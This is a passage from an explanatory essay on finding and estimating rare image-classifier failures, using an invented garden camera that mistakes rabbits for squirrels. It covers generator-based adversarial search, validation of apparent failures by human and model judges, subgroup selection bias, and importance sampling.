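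These figures, which Song and colleagues call success rates, give the share of valid failures among images that the classifier already gets wrong. They don't measure how often the classifier errs in use.

The share also depends on the class. In a related test on two other digit classifiers, people accepted at least 80% of the images for every digit except 1, for which they accepted only 48% with one classifier and 57% with the other. Presumably, few changes to a 1 can fool a classifier and still leave the digit a 1.

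Song and colleagues ran the valid images that fooled one digit classifier through five others, which labelled between 77% and 95% of them correctly. The camera's developers should therefore repeat the search for each new version of their classifier, since it may not share the old version's failures and may have others of its own.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) found that training a classifier on images from Song and colleagues' search quickly protects it against that search, because the generator stays fixed. The same kind of training did not protect the classifier when the generator kept learning to fool it. If testers repeat the original search on a retrained classifier and find no confusions, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is sound.

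### Changing the generator's layers

Dunn and colleagues changed the generator's activations as well as its input code. A generator builds a picture in layers, and the activations are the numbers each layer passes to the next. Changing them in early layers affects shapes and layout, while changing them in late layers affects edges, colours and texture. This gives the search program finer control over the picture than it would have by changing the input code alone.

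In one example, the program started from a picture of a volcano, with "goldfish" as the target label. The program darkened the sky, added erupting lava and a rocky outcrop, and slightly altered the texture of the trees and clouds. The result is still plainly a volcano, but the classifier labelled it a goldfish. The targets were random classes, so most of these confusions would seem absurd to a person. The search found a mislabelling for more than 80% of the starting pictures for each of four ImageNet classifiers.

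Before counting any of these, the researchers had five people check the unaltered pictures, who rejected over a quarter of them (about 53 of every 192) because the generator had not drawn the intended class. Dunn and colleagues argue that the remaining pictures don't need to look like photographs, as long as their class is unmistakable. That is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but the camera's developers also want to know whether a weakness affects real photos, and an obviously artificial picture does not show that, even if it is clearly of a rabbit.

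### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image differs from a starting image just enough to change the classifier's label. A developer can compare the two to see which change was sufficient. A failure generated from scratch has no starting image to compare it with, so its cause may be anything in the picture.

Detect, a tool built by Chen and colleagues, searches for counterfactuals that differ in one feature. It uses a StyleGAN, a type of GAN in which single channels often control recognisable features such as glasses, eyebrows or lighting. Detect ranks the channels by their influence on the classifier, then changes them one at a time. When a change flips the label, it uses hill climbing to find the smallest change that still flips it.

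A flipped label isn't always an error. A glasses detector should change its answer if the program removes a person's glasses, but not if it alters only the eyebrows. Detect uses a vision-language model to judge whether the relevant feature changed, based on the original picture, the altered one and a map of the differences. A channel counts as spurious if it has nothing to do with the task but lowers the classifier's raw score by more than 40%.

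Both glasses detectors in the study were more than 99% accurate, but changes to eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight could lower a detector's confidence, and some changes made it miss glasses that were still clearly visible. Detect's general-purpose version took less time than Mimicry and changed the pictures less. Chen and colleagues got mixed results on how close each tool's images came to the point where the label flips.

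Suppose one channel of a rabbit generator lowers the ears. If lowering them slightly changes the classifier's label from "rabbit" to "squirrel", while equally small changes to the fur, the grass and the light do not, the developers know that the classifier depends on the ears in that picture. But the channels that Detect uses score 0.75 on a standard scale where 1 means full separation, so lowering the ears may also change the shape of the head.

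Changing one feature at a time can also miss failures that require several features together, such as Metzen and colleagues' example of orange minivans in the snow. Detect could find such a failure if the random starting image already showed an orange minivan from behind, but probably not if it showed a silver one in summer.

### Grouping failures into regions

A search can easily produce thousands of failures, far more than anyone wants to label. Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Defuse*, noticed that failures tend to lie close together in latent space, so that one judgement can cover many of them. Their method uses a variational autoencoder, a generator that comes with an encoder for turning existing images into codes. It works in four steps:

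1. Encode every training image, add a little random noise to each code several times, and generate the resulting images. Keep those that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Fit a statistical model that groups the codes of these failures into clusters and works out how many clusters there are.
3. Generate ten new images from each cluster and have people label them. If more than half the labels disagree with the classifier, the cluster counts as a misclassification region, and the majority label applies to all of it.
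4. Generate as many more images from the region as needed, all with that label, and use them to train the classifier further.

One region of handwritten digits contained thin sixes that the classifier labeled as ones. Another region, of German traffic signs, contained 50 km/h signs that it labeled as 80 km/h, an error that could be serious in a car.

| Dataset | Regions found | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after | Accuracy on the regions before | Accuracy on the regions after |
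|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 29.1% | 96.4% |
| House numbers | 6 | 93.2% | 92.8% | 31.2% | 99.9% |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 98.7% | 97.7% | 27.8% | 85.6% |

Accuracy on the regions was low before the extra training partly because a cluster only became a region if the classifier got most of its sample wrong. The accuracy afterwards was measured on new images drawn from the same regions, so it doesn't show how the classifier would do on photos of thin sixes or worn signs. Training on individually labelled failures instead of whole regions was less effective, raising accuracy on the regions to 58.3% for handwritten digits and 65.4% for house numbers.

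Some of the images may have had no clear answer. On average, 79% of the workers agreed on the label of a handwritten digit from a misclassification region, compared with 87% for the other generated digits. For house numbers, agreement was 67%, or just over three workers in five, compared with 83%. The researchers labelled the traffic signs themselves because they could not expect online workers to know all 43 types.

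For the camera, one region might contain pictures of crouching rabbits, and another might contain pictures of rabbits half hidden behind a flowerpot. An owner of the product could understand these two descriptions much more easily than a folder of 5,000 pictures.

### Testing the explanation with real objects

A feature in a generated picture may fool the classifier for reasons that people can't see. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) checked for this by predicting which real objects would cause the same error. They started with pictures of bees and looked for a feature that would make a ResNet-50 label them as flies.

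Their search changes the inner layers of a GAN to produce one small patch, which the program pastes into many different bee pictures. It minimises the average of

(loss for the label "fly") + (penalty for fine, noisy patterns)

over many pictures, positions and distortions of the patch. Because of the averaging, the patch can't depend on the details of one photo. The penalty favours patches with features that a person can recognise.

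Several of the resulting patches contained coloured balls, so the researchers guessed that a bee near coloured circles would look like a fly to the classifier. To test this, they pasted a photo of a traffic light into photos of bees. In one case, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

The prediction could have failed, so this test is better evidence than the patch alone. But Casper and colleagues allowed themselves up to ten natural objects for most of the confusions they tried, and they present the six pictures out of 50 in which the score for the wrong class rose most. The test shows that real objects can cause the error, but it doesn't measure how reliably they do, and photographs of bees in front of traffic lights are rare.

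They also printed ten of their best generated patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, including a banana and a backpack. The classifier's average confidence in the wrong class that the patch was designed to trigger was 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the patches worked well in some photos and hardly at all in others.

If the search keeps adding a tuft of dry grass behind the rabbit, the camera's developers can make a more natural test by using the camera to photograph a real rabbit with a real tuft behind it.

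### Pixel noise and images of nothing

Most research on fooling classifiers has focused on small pixel perturbations. Researchers take a photo that the classifier labels correctly and change each pixel slightly, for example by at most a tenth of the range from black to white. The picture usually looks the same to people, so its correct label isn't in doubt. An attacker could make such changes to a file, but a garden camera is very unlikely to produce the exact pattern by accident.

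A classifier can resist small pixel changes and still be easy to fool with generated images. Song and colleagues tested one digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 94.2% of the test images, no change of up to a tenth of the pixel range could cause an error. The latent search still generated images that the classifier got wrong, and people confirmed 88.8% of them as valid. The guarantee still held because it covered only images very close to the test images. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) likewise found no positive association between resistance to pixel changes and resistance to changes in latent space.

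Dunn and colleagues found that training against pixel noise can even do harm. They measured the average size of the change needed to produce the wrong label, so a higher number means the classifier is harder to fool.

| Classifier | Changes to early layers (shape, layout) | Changes to late layers (edges, texture) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 97 | 24 |
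| ResNet-50, trained against pixel noise (Engstrom version) | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, trained against pixel noise ("Fast" version) | 29 | 102 |

The numbers are comparable only within a column. The special training made the classifiers much harder to fool with texture but about three times easier to fool with shape and layout. Dunn and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a classifier to ignore fine detail and rely more on coarse features, including some that are only coincidentally associated with the class. Since a rabbit's pose is a coarse feature, this kind of training could make the camera's problem worse.

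Fooling images show no object. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) starts with a black image, then repeatedly picks a random pixel and colour channel and sets that channel to a random value. It keeps the change if the chosen class's score rises. After 50,000 tries per class, the median score was 98.02% for a ResNet-50, with 1.25% of the pixels changed, and 99.61% for a Vision Transformer, with 3.62% changed. A person sees a few coloured specks on black. Adding fooling images to the training data as an extra class gave only partial protection, and a longer search still reached scores above 99% on both networks.

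Such an image has no true class among the labels, so it isn't a case of the classifier confusing a rabbit with a squirrel. But it does show that a very high score doesn't prove the picture contains anything, which matters to developers who plan to have the trap spring only when the score exceeds 0.9999.

### Why random changes miss what a directed search finds

Song and colleagues use a simplified classifier to explain why directed search is effective. Its score is a weighted sum of the values in the code. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be.

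Suppose a code has 100 values, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier's margin, its raw score for "rabbit" minus that for "squirrel", is 50 plus the sum of the 100 values. The classifier answers "squirrel" when the margin is below zero. The margin averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so an error requires a margin more than five standard deviations below average, which happens in about one in 3.5 million random pictures. A tester who generates a million pictures will probably see no error.

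A directed search starts from an average picture and computes the gradient, which shows that lowering any of the 100 values lowers the margin. Lowering every value by slightly more than 0.5 causes an error. If the tester instead moves each value by the same amount but chooses up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel. An error would then require all 100 values to go down, which has a chance of one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

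Random changes work better when the code is short. If the code has ten values and the error is equally far from the average picture, only ten changes have to be in the right direction, which happens about once in 1,024 tries. This helps explain why random noise was enough for Defuse, whose codes had 10 or 15 values. Defuse also started from every training image, and some of these were presumably already close to an error.

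In a real classifier, the gradient changes from place to place, and a search can get stuck at a picture where no small step helps, so developers run many searches from different starting codes.

### How rare the failures may be

In the example, a directed search succeeds from practically any starting picture, although the classifier errs only once in 3.5 million pictures. If the average margin were 30 instead of 50, the classifier would err about once in 740 pictures, nearly 5,000 times as often. The directed search would still succeed practically every time, so we couldn't use its success rate to distinguish the two classifiers.

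The failing picture may not look unusual either. A single value that is 0.5 below average is ordinary, but all 100 values being that low at once is extraordinarily rare. The size of the change is somewhat informative, since the worse classifier needs a shift of only 0.3 per value, and this is why Dunn and colleagues report sizes. But the size could at best indicate how often the generator would produce such a picture, not how often one would occur in real gardens. For example, a generator may often draw rabbits on snow because people like to photograph them there, while most of the cameras are in places where it hardly ever snows.

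A picture from a strong search is therefore a lead. The developers can look for real photos that resemble it, as Augustin and colleagues did with images that misled vision-language models, or photograph a similar scene. The failure matters if the picture resembles crouching rabbits, which the cameras photograph 10,000 times a year, but it may never happen in any garden if it depends on a rabbit being under green light with frost on its whiskers.

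A search that finds no confusions does not prove that the classifier is safe. Dunn and colleagues warn that GANs are known to leave out some of the variety in their training data, and that developers must not rely on their method alone.

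## Checking that an apparent failure is a real one

When a developer prompts an image generator for a rabbit and the classifier labels the result "squirrel", either program may be wrong. If the generator drew a squirrel, the label is correct, so the failure is only apparent until someone looks at the image. This check matters when the classifier seldom errs, because the generator's mistakes can easily outnumber the classifier's. It hardly matters for a poor classifier, since most of the apparent failures are genuine.

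### Ten squirrels in every eleven failures

Suppose that a generator draws a squirrel once in 10,000 requests for a rabbit, and that the classifier labels a true rabbit as a squirrel once in 100,000 times. The developers request a million rabbits. They get 100 squirrels, which the classifier labels correctly, and 999,900 rabbits, about ten of which it labels as squirrels. Only about ten of the 110 or so apparent failures are real. Developers who didn't check the images would estimate the confusion rate at about 11 times its true value.

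In general,

genuine share of apparent failures = (1 − g)c / ((1 − g)c + gs)

where g is the share of requests for which the generator draws a squirrel, c is the confusion rate on true rabbits, and s is the share of squirrels that the classifier recognises. The table keeps g at one in 10,000 and s at 1.

| Confusion rate on true rabbits | Apparent failures per million requests | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|
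| 1 in 20 | 50,095 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 110 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 101 | 1% |

The developers could almost skip the check for the crouching pose, which the camera's classifier gets wrong one time in 20. But as the classifier improves, the generator's mistakes account for a larger share of the apparent failures. Even a perfect classifier would have 100 apparent failures per million requests, all caused by the generator.

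Real generators may well be worse than this one. Wiles and colleagues generated ten images of each of 200 ImageNet classes. Of the 2,000 images, 3.95% did not show the right class, and 1.45% showed something from the wrong family in WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. For example, a request for an ocarina sometimes produced a maraca. The generator consistently got only one class wrong, the porcupine, so at least 19 of the 29 wrong-family images came from other classes.

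The 1.45% covers any wrong object, so it can't be compared directly with the rate at which requests for a rabbit produce a squirrel. But if just one in 145 of the wrong objects drawn for a rabbit were a squirrel, the generator would produce one squirrel per 10,000 requests, as in the example.

By the same arithmetic, the flies that the ResNet-50 took for bees may actually have been bees. At baseline this happened in 0.0014% of images, about a thousandth of 1.45%, so a few bees among the requested flies could explain every case. Adding a flower to the prompt may also have made the generator produce more bees, since captions that mention flowers probably go with bees more often than with flies. Longer prompts do cause such mistakes. For example, when Wiles and colleagues asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, they got a lemon and no visible saltshaker.

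This explanation is unlikely for the flies on flowers, because the better of the two Vision Transformers labelled only 0.0027% of them as bees, far fewer than the ResNet-50 did. If the generator had drawn bees instead, that Vision Transformer would presumably have recognised most of them.

### Asking people what the image shows

The developers should show each apparent failure to people who don't know what the generator was asked to produce or how the classifier labeled it. They should also mix in ordinary images of rabbits and squirrels, because people who see only apparent failures may start to expect a particular answer.

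One judge is not enough, even for a simple question. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares two versions of an image generator using human labels. In one round, two labellers disagreed about 46 images, and the same labeller was stricter in 44 of them. Labelling more images would not have removed that difference. The researchers also hid which version had made each image, and tested whether a labeller could guess the version from how the image looked. The camera's developers have a similar problem if the ordinary images they mix in look different from the failures, because a judge could then guess which images are failures.

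### The bird-or-bicycle contest

A picture of a rabbit is a bad test if some people would take it for something else. Brown and colleagues needed a strict rule about this for their contest because prize money depended on whether an attacker's image was valid.

At least three paid judges would look at each submission and say whether it contained a bird, then whether it contained a bicycle, with toys and drawings included. They could answer each question with "definitely" yes or no, or give a best guess. A definite answer also meant that the judge was confident no other judge would say the opposite. The image was valid only if every judge answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The largest bird or bicycle also had to be real, completely visible, inside the frame, and at least half the size of the image.

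The classifier could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. To stop it from abstaining on everything, the rules required it to classify 80% of a private set of clean images correctly. It could abstain on any number of attackers' images, but one confident wrong answer to a valid image would break the defence. Attackers could inspect the classifier's code and internal numbers. The first classifier to last 90 days unbroken would win half of the prize pool.

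Defenders could appeal to a review board if they thought an image was ambiguous. Before paying the main prize, the board would also re-examine every image that the judges had rejected. This second review is useful for any test of rare errors, because a wrongly rejected image could be the only evidence of a failure.

Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* opened a warm-up round with fixed attacks, with the full contest to follow once classifiers could withstand them. On the scoreboard kept by Brown and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet classified every clean image correctly but only 1.6% of those altered by one kind of small pixel change. Classifiers may abstain on a fifth of the images, and the scores leave those images out. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% on every attack.

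According to an April 2020 status note in a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were verifying that entry and preparing to launch the full contest. A listing updated in December 2025 dates the last change to Brown and colleagues' code to 17 September 2020, so the full contest apparently never began. The warm-up could not test the judging rules either, because its attacks only altered pictures whose labels were already known.

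The camera's developers could adopt the rule about unanimous, definite answers, but the other conditions would exclude many of the images they need. A rabbit a few metres away does not fill half the picture, and grass often hides part of it. If all the judges are still certain it is a rabbit, the classifier should get it right.

### Programs as judges

Human judges take time, so developers often use another program to identify what the image shows. The next table shows the results of several checks on the 110 apparent failures from the earlier example. We assume that one person misjudges 5% of squirrels and 5% of rabbits, a vision-language model misjudges 7% of each, and a second classifier mistakes 1% of the squirrels for rabbits and repeats 78% of the first classifier's errors.

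| Check | Squirrels accepted as rabbits, of 100 | Genuine failures kept, of 10 | Genuine share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| One person | 5 | 9.5 | 66% |
| Three people, unanimous | 0.01 | 8.6 | 99.9% |
| Vision-language model | 7 | 9.3 | 57% |
| Second classifier | 1 | 2.2 | 69% |

The row for three people holds only if their mistakes are independent. If one of the squirrels has ears long enough to fool everyone, it will pass no matter how many people check it, and the genuine share falls to about 90%.

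The second classifier causes the developers to miss nearly eight of the ten failures they are looking for. A genuine failure is an image of a rabbit that the first classifier labels "squirrel". If the second classifier has the same fault, it will also label the image "squirrel", and the developers will wrongly conclude that the generator drew the wrong animal.

Wiles and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 from a different random start, and it failed on 78% of the generated images that the first had got wrong. The figure was 77% for two Vision Transformers. Classifiers of several designs that had also trained on a larger photo collection still failed on 39% to 61% of the images. The generator may have drawn some of these images wrongly, and a good classifier should not give those the requested label, so the true overlap could be smaller. A second classifier is more useful when it gives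 the requested label, as with the flies on flowers, than when it repeats the first one's answer.

A vision-language model at least has different training, and some agree fairly well with human judgments. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether 1,045 written descriptions correctly identified what was in a picture, and agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of them. GPT-5.2 had also drafted the reference descriptions and might share their biases, so the researchers added a second judge from another developer, Claude Opus 4.8.

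Automated detectors vary widely in how often their labels match human ones. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three programs that detect unsafe images, using 400 generated images that two people had labelled. The programs' labels matched the human consensus 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time.

High overall agreement can also come mostly from easy cases. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), an automatic method for detecting particular values in generated images agreed with the human majority on 77.5% of 240 judgements. But it found only 19 of the 73 cases in which the majority saw the value. The other 167 agreements were cases in which neither found it. Developers who want to know whether a judge will keep genuine failures therefore have to test it on images that the classifier gets wrong, and count how many of the true rabbits it accepts.

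A biased judge can even reverse a comparison between models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) examines how often vision-language models give answers that the image does not support. Human annotators found such answers in 24.6% of the responses they checked, while two model judges reported 39.0% and 49.0%. The annotators also found the original model worse than two modified versions of it, but one judge ranked one of those versions below the original, and the other judge ranked both below it. Two annotators worked without seeing the judges' verdicts, and a third settled their 99 disagreements without seeing either label.

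### Whether the image is realistic enough

A generated image may clearly show a rabbit and still be misclassified only because it is generated. Requiring the image to be indistinguishable from a photo would be too strict. *GenSyn10* (2026) reports that detectors trained to separate small real photos from generated ones came close to perfect accuracy. Their accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points on images from a generator they had not trained on, so they relied partly on traces of particular generators.

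*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) finds the same for four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. The researchers used descriptions of real photos as prompts so that both sets of images had similar contents, but a classifier still told them apart with very high confidence. To show a possible consequence, they trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled photos. It did badly on photos, and no test on generated images alone could have revealed this. Nobody would train a product this way, and for the generators they studied, error on generated images gave at least a rough indication of error on real ones.

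Generated images can make a test too hard or too easy, depending on the images. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), an older ImageNet classifier had the right answer among its top three labels for about 83.4% of real photos of cats and dogs, but for only 14.7% of synthetic ones. Most failures on that synthetic set would be of little use to a developer who cares about photos. *What's in Common?* (2025), which tests models on comparing several scenes, also found synthetic images generally harder. The synthetic images included green marble backgrounds and a rubber duck as big as a remote control, so unusual content may explain part of the difference.

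The opposite happened in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, where all 13 classifiers trained on generated images scored higher on images from their own generator than on photos. The gap was especially large for the classifier trained on images from the "turbo" version of Stable Diffusion XL, which scored 99.2% on generated images and 10.3% on photos. Turbo versions produce images in fewer steps, so a developer who needs a million images of rabbits may be tempted to use one.

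As a control, the developers can generate ordinary rabbits with the same program and run the classifier on them. If it classifies these about as accurately as photos, the general look of generated images does not explain the failures. The difficult prompt might still cause a flaw in the image, such as a crouching rabbit whose hind legs merge into something like a tail. Judges can reject images with flaws they notice, but only real photos that produce the same confusion can rule out the flaws they miss. Wiles and colleagues found such photos for some of their confusions, as did Metzen and colleagues.

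### Whether it belongs to the intended subgroup

The developers can attribute a failure to the crouching pose only if the rabbits in the images are crouching. When Metzen and colleagues named each of their 100 combinations of car colour, background and type in a prompt, CLIP assigned about 89% of the images to the requested combination on average, and never less than 85%. This check did not cover viewpoint or pose.

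An image that fails the subgroup check can still show a real classifier error. If the classifier labels an upright rabbit as a squirrel, the developers should keep the image and file it under the right description. The check mainly affects the measured failure rate. Suppose the developers request 1,000 images of crouching rabbits, and the classifier fails on 5% of the rabbits that are crouching and on none of the others. If 890 are crouching, the developers will see about 45 failures and measure a rate of 4.5%. If only 100 are, they will see about five and measure 0.5%.

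They should also inspect a random sample of the images that the classifier got right, to check whether the generator drew the hard case at all. They will not notice the second problem by looking at failures alone.

Some gaps in a test come from what the generator tends to draw. ImageNet's training set contains a picture of a lawnmower falling from the sky. Wiles and colleagues point out that a generator asked simply for a lawnmower might almost never produce such an image. Metzen and colleagues raise a more serious case, in which the generator cannot draw people from some marginalised group, so the test will not show that the classifier does badly on them.

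Image generators can also produce rare things too often. Wiles and colleagues found a blue crayfish in 9% of 100 generated images of crayfish, although only an estimated one in 10,000 crayfish is blue. Suppose a classifier mislabels a tenth of all blue crayfish and no others. Its failure rate would be 0.9% on the generated images and 0.001% on crayfish in the wild. The failures found on the generated images would be real, but their rate would be 900 times the rate in the wild.

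### The worst of 1,230 subgroups

A subgroup can also have a high measured failure rate by chance. Metzen and colleagues ranked 1,230 subgroups of minivans using 16 images of each. If the classifier's true failure rate were 5% in every subgroup, most would have one failure or none, but about eight or nine would have at least four. The worst would most likely have five, a measured rate of 31%, which is about six times the true rate.

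Developers can correct for this by generating new images for the top-ranked subgroup and ignoring the first 16. With 1,000 new images, the invented subgroup would have about 50 failures, and they would see that it is ordinary.

A test of this kind confirmed the failure on orange minivans in the snow. One classifier labelled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowplows. At most 16 of those images can have been used to rank the subgroup, so luck in the ranking cannot explain the result. The median scores that put subgroups at the top of the ranking are less reliable, because each comes from the same 16 images used to rank that subgroup.

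Wiles and colleagues also repeated their test of flies on flowers, with ten new runs and a slightly looser definition of failure. The average failure rate was 0.58%, compared with 0.72% the first time. For crayfish in nets, it was 2.09%, compared with 1.73%, so neither confusion was due to chance in a single batch.

Generating more images does not help if the generator keeps drawing the wrong class. When subgroups are ranked by their score for "squirrel", those in which the generator often draws squirrels by mistake rank higher. Using the median score gives some protection while such images are in the minority. If most images in a subgroup show the wrong class, the classifier's correct answers will move that subgroup to the top, and each new batch will give the same result. Metzen and colleagues say these cases cannot be reliably recognised without a person or some other source of true labels,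 though they did not encounter the problem in the domains they tested.

Developers who retest several subgroups and report only the worst will bring back some of the bias. If they retest 20 of the invented subgroups on 100 new images each, the highest rate will typically be around 9%, still nearly twice the true rate. They can avoid this by choosing one subgroup from the retest and measuring it again on images not used to choose it.

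## Estimating how often the confusion will occur in use

The camera's developers have checked 300 failures, so they know that their classifier can mistake a rabbit for a squirrel. They can't tell from these failures how many rabbits the trap will catch next year, because a week of directed search could find that many whether the classifier errs once in a thousand pictures or once in a billion. To estimate the rate, they also need to know how they chose the images they tried and how often such images occur in gardens.

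### Adding up the subgroups

Suppose the developers divide all rabbit pictures into subgroups that don't overlap. Then

overall confusion rate = Σ (share of rabbit pictures in subgroup s) × (confusion rate in subgroup s)

For the invented camera, the true rate is 0.001 × 0.05 for crouching rabbits plus 0.999 × 0.000001 for all others, or about one in 20,000.

To estimate how often the classifier fails on crouching rabbits, the developers collect 100 photos of them without looking at the classifier's answers, then check the answers and find five failures. The estimated failure rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 11.3%. If the true rate were 1.6%, five or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 11.3%, five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The cameras take 10,000 pictures of crouching rabbits a year, so the developers should expect between 160 and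 1,130 failures a year from this pose. If they checked 1,000 photos and found 50 failures, the range would narrow to between 370 and 650.

More test photos do nothing to correct a wrong assumption about how common the pose is.

| Assumed share of rabbit pictures | Crouching rabbits a year | Failures a year, from 5 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 16 to 113 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 160 to 1,130 |
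| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1,600 to 11,300 |

To measure the share of rabbit pictures that show a crouching rabbit, the developers can look through random pictures from installed cameras and count the crouching rabbits, regardless of how the classifier labeled them. They might count ten in 10,000 rabbit pictures, which is compatible with an average of about 5 to 18. The pose causes about 80 failures a year if the share and the confusion rate are both at the low ends of their intervals, and about 2,100 if both are at the high ends.

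The rest of the sum is harder to estimate. The developers found no failures in a test of 1,000 random rabbit photos, but that only limits the confusion rate to 0.3%, or 30,000 failures a year. There may also be subgroups that nobody has thought of. If these make up a thousandth of rabbit pictures, they could add anywhere from zero to 10,000 failures a year, and the results for crouching rabbits don't narrow that range. The estimate of 160 to 1,130 therefore covers only one pose, and the total could be far higher.

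### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets developers test difficult images more often than they occur in use and still estimate the overall rate, by correcting for the difference. Let p(x) be how often image x occurs in use, q(x) how often the developers' test draws it, and F(x) 1 if the classifier makes the confusion on x and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, so

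confusion rate = Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × F(x)

The right-hand side is an average over images drawn at the test's frequencies, in which each failure counts for w(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. With n test images, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ)

If the test draws an image 500 times as often as it occurs in use, the estimate gives that image a weight of 1/500. The method works only if the test can draw every kind of failing image that occurs in use.

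Nobody can write down p(x) for every possible photo, but the developers can calculate the weights without it if they fix how many images to take from each subgroup and choose at random within it. The weight is then the subgroup's share in use divided by its share in the test. Suppose they test 500 photos of crouching rabbits and 500 others. Each crouching rabbit has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the developers see the expected 25 failures in this pose, they would estimate a failure rate of 25 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 20,000. In 1,000 random photos, they would probably have seen no failures.

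A single wrong weight can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose the developers replace 100 of the other rabbits with rabbits sitting in flowerpots, and the classifier fails on one of them. If one rabbit picture in 100,000 shows a rabbit in a flowerpot, this failure has a weight of 0.0001 and adds one failure to the yearly estimate. If the developers wrongly guess that one in 100 does, the weight is 0.1 and the same failure adds 1,000, which triples the estimate from about 500 to about 1,500.

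Even a correct weight can cause trouble if it is large, because the estimate is right only on average over many tests and the developers run just one. In the test with 500 crouching and 500 other rabbits, each of the others has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would add 20,000 to the yearly estimate. This happens in about one such test in 2,000. The estimates from the other 1,999 leave out the ten or so failures a year that non-crouching rabbits cause.

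### Weights for generated and noisy images

With an image generator, p(x) is easier to obtain, because the developers know how it draws its codes. Recall the simplified classifier whose margin is 50 plus the sum of 100 random values, and which errs on one random picture in 3.5 million. If the developers draw each value from a bell curve centred on −0.5 instead of 0, about half of the pictures fail. Each failure then has the weight

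w = exp(0.5 × S + 12.5)

where S is the sum of the 100 values. A picture that only just fails has S = −50 and counts for about one 270,000th. With 1,000 pictures, the estimate will usually be within 15% of the true rate. Plain random sampling would need about 600 million pictures for the same precision. But the result is a rate for the generator's pictures, not for gardens.

Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, applied importance sampling to an image classifier that recognised German traffic signs with 98.7% accuracy. They took one correctly classified photo of each type of sign and added random noise to every pixel. They then trained a second, small network to predict which noisy signs the classifier would get wrong. They used this network to compute the most probable failures and drew new noise mostly around those.

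The classifier failed on an estimated two noisy signs in a million. Reducing the relative error of this estimate to 10% took about 419,000 samples, while random sampling needed 18 million, 43 times as many. In a rarer case, random sampling would have needed 659 times as many, but its sample count was calculated from a formula because running it would have taken too long. A random test of 100,000 noisy signs produced one failure, which on its own would suggest a rate five times too high.

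Finding the first 100 of these most probable failures took 72 hours, and Arief and colleagues stopped there although many more remained. Their test therefore sampled failures unlike those 100 less often, which can make an estimate unstable, though theirs came within 2% of the reference value. Their problem was also narrower than the camera's, because they chose the probabilities of the noise and so knew them exactly, while no one knows the exact probabilities for rabbits in gardens.

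### Learning where failures are likely

Developers who don't know which images to favour may be able to find out from weaker versions of the same system. Uesato and colleagues did this with agents that kept a simulated body standing and agents that steered a simulated car. The final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, but they had failed often early in training. The researchers trained a network on those early failures to predict how likely an agent was to fail under given starting conditions. To find a failure of the final agent, they sampled many starting conditions and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk.

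| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 runs | 5 runs | 198-fold |
| Find one failure, standing | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14-fold |
| Estimate the failure rate, standing | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34-fold |

The rows on finding failures give medians over five agents. In the other two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

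Estimating saves much less than finding because the test has to include every kind of failure, not just the easiest kind to trigger. Uesato and colleagues showed that the best test draws each starting condition in proportion to

p(x) × √f(x)

where f(x) is the probability of failure from x. The camera's two subgroups can stand in for starting conditions. To find a failure, the developers should test only crouching rabbits, which takes about 1,000 times fewer photos than random testing. To estimate the overall rate, the formula assigns only 18% of the photos to crouching rabbits and 82% to the others, because there are so many others that even a tiny confusion rate among them matters. The saving is then 34-fold, which happens to match the result for the standing agent.

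The better estimates also helped in choosing among the 50 saved versions of the standing agent, most of which had tied under random testing. The version chosen using the guided test was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

To do the same for the camera, the developers would need saved copies of the classifier from early in its training. They would also need a description of each picture, such as a prompt or a generator's code, that a predictor could use before anyone has checked the picture, and they would need to know how often each description occurs in use. A simulator can detect automatically whether a body has fallen, but people would have to confirm that each picture shows a rabbit. The early copies would also have to fail in similar ways to the final one. If they get every dark picture wrong while the final classifier fails only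 on crouching rabbits, the developers will test the wrong pictures. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and using the random test's result if it finds several failures. In the worst case, this doubles the amount of testing.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

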